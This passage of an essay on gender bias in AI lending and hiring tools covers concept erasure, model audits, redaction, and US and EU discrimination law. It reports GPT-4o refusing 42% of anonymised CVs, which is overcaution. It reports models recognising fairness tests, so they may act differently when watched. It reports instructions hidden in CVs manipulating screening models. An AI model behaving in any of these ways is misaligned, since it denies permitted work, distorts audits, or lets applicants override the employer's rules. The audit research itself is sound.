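4. When the model reads a new application, replace each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) × *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. If the men's average lies at 4 and the women's at 2, *b* is 3. Every activation then moves to 3 along this direction and stays where it was in all the others.

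Karvonen and Marks used the scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues to find the directions for gender and race, then applied those directions to the CVs. Gaps fell to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and never exceeded 2.5. The method also reduced racial gaps when a CV signaled race through a historically Black college rather than the applicant's name. The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a standard test of general knowledge.

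The side effects could be larger than that test suggests. In the realistic setting, one edited model accepted 67% of candidates, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower rate would add only 6 points to the average, less than half of the 13.5-point rise.

This edit does impose a mathematical constraint, since every activation ends up at exactly *b*, but it constrains one direction inside the model, not the model's decisions. Information about gender can survive elsewhere. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests on Llama 2, a 2023 model, that tried to switch a person's represented gender rather than neutralise it. After one common edit, the model favoured words for the new gender in 92.6% of cases, yet a newly trained classifier could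 still identify the original gender from the activations with 99.3% accuracy. A more elaborate edit reduced that accuracy to 63.3% but also removed some information about the person's profession.

Most employers could not use these methods anyway, because the methods require access to the model's internals. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers that access to their main models.

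### Why audits disagree about direction

If language models simply repeated old prejudices, one would expect them to favor men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found this in only one of 13 models, and it was the oldest. They drew on about 6,000 real American job postings and created 48,048 pairs of candidates with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The prompt contained no warning about discrimination. These are six of the results:

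| Model | Released | Share of "yes" | Men's rate minus women's, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
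| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

Ten of the 12 newer models favored women, most of them only slightly. Only Claude 3 Haiku would have failed the four-fifths rule. Its output was "yes" for about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.79 with men disadvantaged.

GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the man and the woman in about 7% of pairs, favoring each almost equally often. Its selection rates for men and women were therefore nearly equal, which is one sense of neutrality, but it failed the flip test for thousands of pairs. Some of these reversals may have been caused by particular names rather than gender.

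*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested some of the newest models in any of these audits, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, at least as much as the largest effect of race or gender. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it could have missed small effects, and it signalled gender only through names.

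The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran submitted the same application under four names, and the models ranked the four candidates equally every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models usually identified a test of fairness. The equal rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the models treat real candidates, whose applications differ. The researchers relied instead on rankings that mixed applications of different quality, which the models almost never described as fairness tests when asked an open question.

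#### The question and the cue

The same model can favor women on one question and men on another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 more for men. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the same model had answered "yes" for women more often than for men, by 1.85 points.

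The versions differed in wording as well as in name. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a smaller experiment with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the name line and the wording separately. Where the name line had a measurable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

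Earlier models also showed the contrast between hiring and pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on models that are now obsolete. The models were more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but most of them suggested lower pay for women. An instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not consistently reduce either gap.

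Results also depend on how an audit signals gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, left out names. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and added hobbies, activities, volunteering and languages that people associate with a gender and an ethnic group, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. The 18 models they tested tended to favor Chinese and white men. A preference for women's names can therefore coexist with a preference for hobbies that people associate with men. An instruction not to consider gender might have no effect on the preference for those hobbies, because a hobby only implies gender.

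Researchers do not know why many newer models favor women's names. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that training meant to counteract sexism and racism might have overcorrected, or that the people who rated the answers had different views from the average voter. Gao and colleagues favor a similar explanation, and suggest that developers have since moved towards neutrality as their methods improved. None of these studies compared versions of one model with and without the training in question, which would test these explanations much better.

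### Developers' written rules

Developers also write general rules for their models' behavior and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values Claude should weigh. It also tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against Claude's users. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should apply consistent standards across demographic groups except where law or policy requires otherwise.

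Neither document sets a maximum gap or an impact ratio, so the lender's board still has to make most of the decisions. OpenAI's wording is closer to blindness to gender than to equal selection rates, while Anthropic's could support either. Anthropic's specific rule about users may not apply to a loan applicant, who is often not a user but someone described in the lender's prompt. A developer's rule reaches the model through training, so the model can depart from it just as it can depart from a prompt.

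### What a lender can still guarantee

The lender can enforce its rule outside the model. If it wants the model to be blind to gender, it can remove information that reveals gender before the model reads the application. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace every name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost vanished. The male and female versions were now identical, so any remaining difference was random. This holds whatever the model has learned. However, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs with placeholders.

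The lender should not leave redaction to the model. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. When they supplied the blind copy's answer directly, the models mostly adopted it and the differences between groups disappeared. But when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and could choose whether to use the tool, it used it only 24% of the time. A third of its redacted questions still contained "he" or "she".

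Removing names and pronouns can leave other cues to gender. The models that Tan and colleagues tested identified candidates' gender from the hobbies and activities in their CVs, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.98. These CVs were deliberately stereotyped, so real ones probably reveal less. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained easy to predict in German CVs written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, because the models had used a few neutral words more often for one gender than the other. A lender can avoid much of this problem by extracting only the facts it needs, such as income and existing debts, and discarding the rest of the text, though those facts can still be proxies for gender.

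If the board wants equal selection rates, the lender can ask the model to score each applicant and then rank men and women separately, as with any other classifier. If the lender approves the 300 highest-scoring men and the 300 highest-scoring women, with a lottery for ties, both selection rates are exactly 60%, whatever the prompt contains. Regulation B again prohibits American lenders from doing this.

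A fixed cut-off for each gender is less reliable than a fixed number of approvals, because scores depend on the model and the prompt. On the same Japanese CVs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average score of about 3.8, while the other four models averaged between 6.5 and 7. A lender that switches models without resetting its cut-offs could approve almost nobody.

#### Testing the whole system

Testing provides a weaker, statistical guarantee, and only for the system the lender tested. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that an employer should audit the complete configuration, including the prompts, the form of the answer and the controls on who may change a decision. In their experiments on 210 CVs, the configuration strongly affected whether candidates could manipulate the model by hiding instructions in their CVs. These instructions succeeded about 96% of the time in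 the least protected set-up, but less than 6% of the time when the CV was clearly separated from the employer's instructions and there were explicit rules about who had authority. The hidden instructions concerned qualifications, not gender, but if an applicant's sentence can override the employer's screening rules, it could presumably override "do not consider gender" too.

A lender can easily run paired tests on a language model by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's. These tests are also fairly precise. If 7% of pairs receive different answers, as with GPT-5.4-mini, 500 pairs measure the gap to within about 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for separate samples of 500 men and 500 women at the same approval rate. The lender would have to repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompt, even a new paragraph about the company's culture.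 It would also have to compare approval rates among its real male and female applicants, because a paired test, like any flip test, misses gaps that arise from proxies.

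## Should outcomes be constrained? The arguments and the law

The lender's board can have equal approval rates if it is willing to pay for them. Whether it should want them is a moral question on which people who favor equality between men and women disagree. Some object to a 20-point gap in approvals, while others object to a lender considering sex in order to close it. Since April 2025, the US government has been dismantling federal rules about outcomes, while EU law has kept its own.

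### The case for an outcome rule

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The labels record decisions that treated women worse than men.
2. A model fitted to those labels repeats that treatment.
3. Nobody can separate the unfair part from the rest, case by case.
4. Equal outcomes are then the best available standard.

Whether labels record unfair treatment depends on the label. "Approved by an officer" recorded it in the lender's case, because the officers refused creditworthy people over career breaks. "Repaid" may reflect unfairness too, for instance if employers underpay women and low pay leads to defaults. But that label still accurately records who repaid, and a woman with a 50% chance of repaying has that chance whatever caused it. A rule that ignores her chance of repaying makes the lender pay for other people's discrimination, which needs a separate justification.

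The best-supported claim is that models reproduce the preferences in their labels. Isley and colleagues trained an admissions model without gender as an input, and it still reproduced about nine-tenths of an artificial preference for men in the labels.

The claim that nobody can separate the unfair part is true less often. The lender separated it by comparing the officers' decisions with repayment records. Switching to the "repaid" label then narrowed the gap and raised the expected gain, whereas an outcome rule alone could have left the refusals over career breaks in place. The unfair part is much harder to separate in hiring, where employers seldom learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

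Even then, it doesn't follow that outcomes should be equal. Suppose the lender knows only that a fair process would produce a gap between 0 and 20 points. A rule that allows no gap could be wrong by 20 points, while a rule that sets the gap at 10 could be wrong by at most 10. Supporters of equal outcomes can reply that leaving an injustice in place is worse than overcorrecting for it, and that any target other than equality requires an estimate, which a firm with money at stake can bias in its own favor. That is a good reason to start from equality but let a firm defend a gap if it has solid evidence for one, which is roughly how the four-fifths rule works.

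Another argument for outcome rules is that credit and jobs affect so much else in people's lives that large gaps between men and women may be worth reducing even if every label and score is accurate. The difficulty is deciding who should bear the burden. If the lender approves 100 more women from the 0.5 band, it loses 10 units, and about 50 of the women default. A government that wants more women to have credit could guarantee some of the loans, which would spread the lender's losses but would not protect the women who default.

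### The case against an outcome rule

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Every applicant has a right to a decision made without regard to sex.
2. Equalising outcomes requires regard to sex at some step.
3. Equalising outcomes therefore wrongs somebody.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025), describes a principle that people should be "treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group".

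Treating people as individuals can't mean avoiding statistics about groups, because every credit score relies on them. The lender refuses a man in the 0.5 band because half the people with similar records default, although he may be one who would repay. The objection must therefore be to using sex in particular. One reason for it is that sex has influenced so many decisions about people's lives that one more adds to a pattern. This is a better reason than the fact that people don't choose their sex, because they don't choose their age either, and Regulation B lets lenders use age in a sound scoring system. But anyone who objects to adding to the pattern also has grounds to care about the pattern itself, and therefore about outcomes.

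A more practical argument for blindness is that if firms may consider sex for good purposes, some will use that permission for bad ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. Svea Ekonomi, for example, could have defended its scoring system by pointing to real default rates. On this view, blindness is a safeguard, although many people in the survey by Nyarko and colleagues seemed to regard it as something each applicant is owed. A safeguard can have exceptions where it does harm, as it may when a gender-blind credit model overestimates the risk of lending to women.

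To equalise outcomes for men and women, a lender has to consider sex at some point. Even if it chooses among gender-blind policies, it has to know how each one affects men and women. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the lender wrongs an applicant.

- With separate thresholds and a 60% approval rate for each gender, the lender refuses 50 of the 150 men in the 0.7 band. Each of them can truthfully complain that a woman with the same score would have received a loan.
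- If the lender instead approves everyone in the 0.5 band, men and women alike, both approval rates are 80%. No man loses a loan, and changing an applicant's recorded gender would change nothing. The lender chose this policy because of its effect on women, and it gives up 20 units of gain, but it's hard to name an applicant it has wronged.

The argument is therefore much stronger against separate thresholds than against outcome rules in general. Its supporters can still object that it is wrong to choose any policy for its effect on one sex, even if the policy harms nobody. That principle goes further than a right to be judged without regard to sex. Under it, an employer would also be wrong to advertise more widely because few women had applied.

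### Gender in training and gender in a decision

American law draws a similar distinction between designing a test and altering its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. But the Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

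By analogy, an employer that uses gender to train a model but not to apply it is designing a test, while one that sets separate thresholds for men and women is altering the results. Since 1991, Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust employment-test scores or use different cut-offs by sex.

The analogy has limits. A constrained model that never receives gender can still, in effect, apply separate thresholds to men and women, and a court that looked only at its inputs would miss this. Women may also lose out, as some did in the admissions experiment by Lipton and colleagues.

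In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a race-neutral action counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Among other authorities, it cited Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions to a selective high school in Virginia. An appeals court had upheld the school's policy, so courts have not generally accepted the Office's position.

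### An equally accurate, less unequal model

Some of the dispute disappears if the lender can find a model that predicts repayment just as well but has a smaller gap between men's and women's outcomes. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others argue that such models often exist, because many models can predict the same outcome equally well, and that firms should have a duty to look for them.

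The lender's current model puts 500 people in the 0.7 and 0.5 bands and approves the 300 in the 0.7 band. Suppose a second model, which also ignores gender, gives more weight to rent payments and less to length of employment. It keeps the same people in the 0.9 band but sorts the other 500 differently.

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from the 500 | 150 men, 150 women | 120 men, 180 women |
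| Repayment among those approved | 70% | 70% |
| Repayment among those refused | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rates overall, men / women | 70% / 50% | 64% / 56% |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lender's expected gain | 120 units | 120 units |

The second model is no worse for the lender, and it cuts the gap from 20 points to 8. Some men lose loans they would have received under the current model, but they have no obvious claim to that model over the second. If the lender had built the second model first, nobody would have thought it discriminated against men.

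Such a search can't guarantee any particular gap, and a second model like this one may not exist. The search can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 20 points, and tests each on a separate sample of 500 men and 500 women. By chance alone, the smallest measured gap will be about 14 points. The lender therefore has to test the model it selects again on new applicants. If it uses one sample for all 20 models, their errors will tend to move together, and the gap will usually be understated by less.

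### How American law treated unequal outcomes before 2025

US law prohibits disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected attribute. In some fields, it also prohibits neutral practices that have a disparate impact. The Constitution prohibits only disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts rule that favored veterans for state jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the Court upheld the rule because the state had not adopted it in order to disadvantage women.

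Disparate-impact liability comes from statutes and from how courts and agencies read them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electricity company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade such requirements even without an intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991, as a procedure with three steps:

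1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative.

This law never required equal selection rates. A fire service with a strength test that matches the job could hire twice as many men as women and still win at the second step. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, makes a similar point about AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). In her view, the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

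### The federal reversal

Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, within 45 days and existing court settlements within 90. The order describes the law as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That is hard to reconcile with the three steps, under which a gap only begins a case. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, called the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law in its response, *Trump’s Executive Order*.

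The order could not repeal a statute, but agencies could change their own rules and priorities. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, later gave up disparate-impact cases as well. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

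#### Credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", modelled on *Griggs*, from Regulation B, and this is the change that matters most for the hypothetical lender. The regulation's official commentary had given the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which could lead lenders to reject more women than men. Under the test, a lender could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

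On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule ending the effects test, and the rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The law firm Husch Blackwell notes that in nearly 50 years the agency had never taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act excludes disparate-impact liability. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, said that most opposed the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

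The ban on considering sex remains, and the lender's unconstrained policy still complies with it, as it did before July 2026. But the regulation no longer gives anyone a basis for challenging the policy's 20-point gap. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, which had let lenders openly favor groups with particular needs. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, concludes that the rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. A lender that wants to approve more women now has fewer lawful ways to do so.

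The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation of the Act. The CFPB has a reasonable argument, because the Act's text forbids discrimination on the basis of sex and does not mention effects.

#### Whether outcome rules make models produce falsehoods

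In December 2025, Trump signed a second order, about state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asserts that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

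The charge is correct for only some ways of enforcing an outcome rule. A score of 0.5 means that half of such applicants repay, which can be false, whereas approving an applicant is an action, which can be unwise or unfair but not false. Setting separate thresholds for men and women changes whom the lender approves but leaves every score unchanged. The method of Feng and colleagues instead averages men's and women's scores, and the results would be false if the lender presented them as chances of repayment. Reweighting can distort scores similarly.

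The charge also assumes that the unconstrained model was accurate. The model that copied the loan officers underrated people with career breaks. If there are no repayment records to correct it with, a constraint may make its decisions more accurate, as Blum and Stangl proved for certain kinds of corrupted label.

Colorado's 2024 law set no maximum gap in outcomes between groups. It required developers and users of AI systems in areas such as lending and hiring to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government intervened on the company's side. In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with one that relies mainly on telling people when automated systems affect important decisions about them and explaining unfavorable results. As a result, no court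 decided whether the original law would have made any model less truthful.

#### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law. Its opinion of June 9, 2026, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the document that contains the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The argument has three steps:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal laws, not equal results.
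2. If the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers into doing so.
3. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that is liable for effects alone will be under pressure to balance its workforce by race.

The Office does not conclude that Title VII is invalid. It proposes to read the statute so that unequal effects are used only to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer needs to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that would be equally effective, taking cost into account.

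The more easily employers can prove that a good test measures what the job requires, the less pressure they face to hire by quota. The Office's best example of this pressure is *Ricci*, but the Supreme Court held in that case that the city had lacked good reason to fear liability. The Office replies that the case shows how employers behave even when the danger isn't real. It also objects that the guidelines make a test's value hard to prove, with 19 to 34 "essential" requirements for documentation alone, depending on the kind of proof.

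The proposed limits do not fully match the statute. It uses the words "business necessity", which the Office reads as little more than "helpful", and it does not contain the phrase "equally effective". Congress also tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that the Office relies on. The Office can answer that the same standard appeared in a 1988 opinion, although only four justices joined that part.

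The constitutional argument is weaker for gender than for race. Courts apply a very strict test when the government classifies people by race, and a somewhat less strict one when it classifies them by sex. Title VII also allows sex, but not race, to be a genuine qualification for a few jobs. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* recounts that Congress added sex to Title VII in a last-minute amendment to a bill mainly about race. Race and sex have followed the same rules on disparate impact since. The opinion deals almost entirely with race, and its main support on sex is a 2011 appeals court decision that applied *Ricci* to an employer's measures based on both race and sex.

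The three limits would make it very hard to challenge a classifier over its outcomes. Training keeps features because they help predict the label, so an employer could nearly always describe the result as reasonable. Even if the model was trained on biased approvals, the employer could plausibly argue that career breaks matter for the job. The requirement of an equally effective alternative would rule out most remedies. If the lender's figures described an employer, approving 30 more women to satisfy the four-fifths rule would lose 3 units, so it would not count as equally effective. The second model, which has a gap of 8 points and loses nothing, would count, but the person suing would have to find it.

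### What remains in force in the United States

Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel guide federal agencies, not courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that this one does not amend Title VII or eliminate private and state-law claims. But the EEOC has begun to act on the same view. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on July 6, 2026, and plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

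#### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading private case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday over its hiring software in 2023, after employers that used the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of those employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Akin notes that the ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision-making was automated.

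In May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants who might join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal over the age-related disparate-impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

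The Workday case shows that private people can still sue over an algorithm's outcomes, but it offers limited reassurance about gender. The claims that have advanced furthest concern age, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion because age has less constitutional protection. In June 2026, Judge Lin dismissed a disparate-impact claim based on race but allowed a disability claim and claims under California law to proceed, as HR Dive also reported. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools in California.

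A May 2026 ruling may matter more for other cases. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in giving legal advice. A firm that tests this way can measure the disparity in its own outcomes and keep the result private. Applicants would then have to prove without those tests that a specific practice caused a disparity and that a better model exists.

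#### State law and missing records

Several states still have their own rules about outcomes. In 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including that its automated underwriting had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating by sex or other protected attributes. Both of Trump's orders direct the Attorney General to look for ways to override state laws of this kind, but the orders don't override those laws by themselves.

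Enforcing any of these laws requires records of gender, and the federal government is collecting fewer of them. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report how many men and women work in each of ten broad job categories. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, arguing partly that the data might promote discrimination, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The commission voted on December 8 to drop it, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so outsiders couldn't use them to calculate selection rates, but could use them to see which firms employed surprisingly few women.

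### European law

EU law on indirect discrimination puts more of the burden on the firm. In a 2017 case from Greece, the police academy had a height rule similar to the fire service's. Male and female candidates both had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The Court of Justice found that this disadvantaged far more women than men. It doubted that the rule was necessary, since many police duties need little physical strength and the academy could test strength directly.

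| | US employment law: the statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | A particular practice with a disparate impact | The same, with strict proof of cause | Facts suggesting that a practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage |
| How the firm can justify the practice | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A reasonable way to serve a valid purpose | An appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
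| Who must deal with alternatives | The person suing | The person suing, who must match the firm's costs | The firm, as part of proving necessity |

In Europe, the lender would have to explain why it needs a model with a 20-point gap if an equally good one has a gap of 8. Avoiding defaults is clearly a legitimate aim, but the lender would also need to show that it could not achieve this aim with less harm to women. Cost matters less than in the American opinion. In a 1998 case about Irish civil servants who shared jobs, most of them women, the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. It is less clear whether this principle covers extra loan defaults, because predicting defaults is the whole purpose of a credit score.

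#### Limits on favoring women

EU law restricts the lender's freedom to equalise approval rates. The Court of Justice has limited positive action (measures that favour an underrepresented sex) in a series of cases about public employment.

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women held fewer than half the posts.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him.
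- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred candidates of the underrepresented sex even if they were less qualified.

Separate thresholds of 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women most resemble the Swedish rule, if a repayment score counts as a qualification. A tie-break between men and women with equal scores would be easier to defend, but only if it took individual circumstances into account. For goods and services, including loans, the 2004 directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, but it does not clearly let a private lender do so on its own initiative. Searching for a less unequal model that ignores gender avoids most of this legal difficulty.

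#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify whether to equalize selection rates or error rates, so a developer still has to look to discrimination law for the standard. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for credit and hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

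The Act also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission beyond high-risk systems.

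Recorded sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so a European lender can usually collect it to test for bias under the ordinary rules on personal data. US law still prohibits lenders from doing this for most loans.
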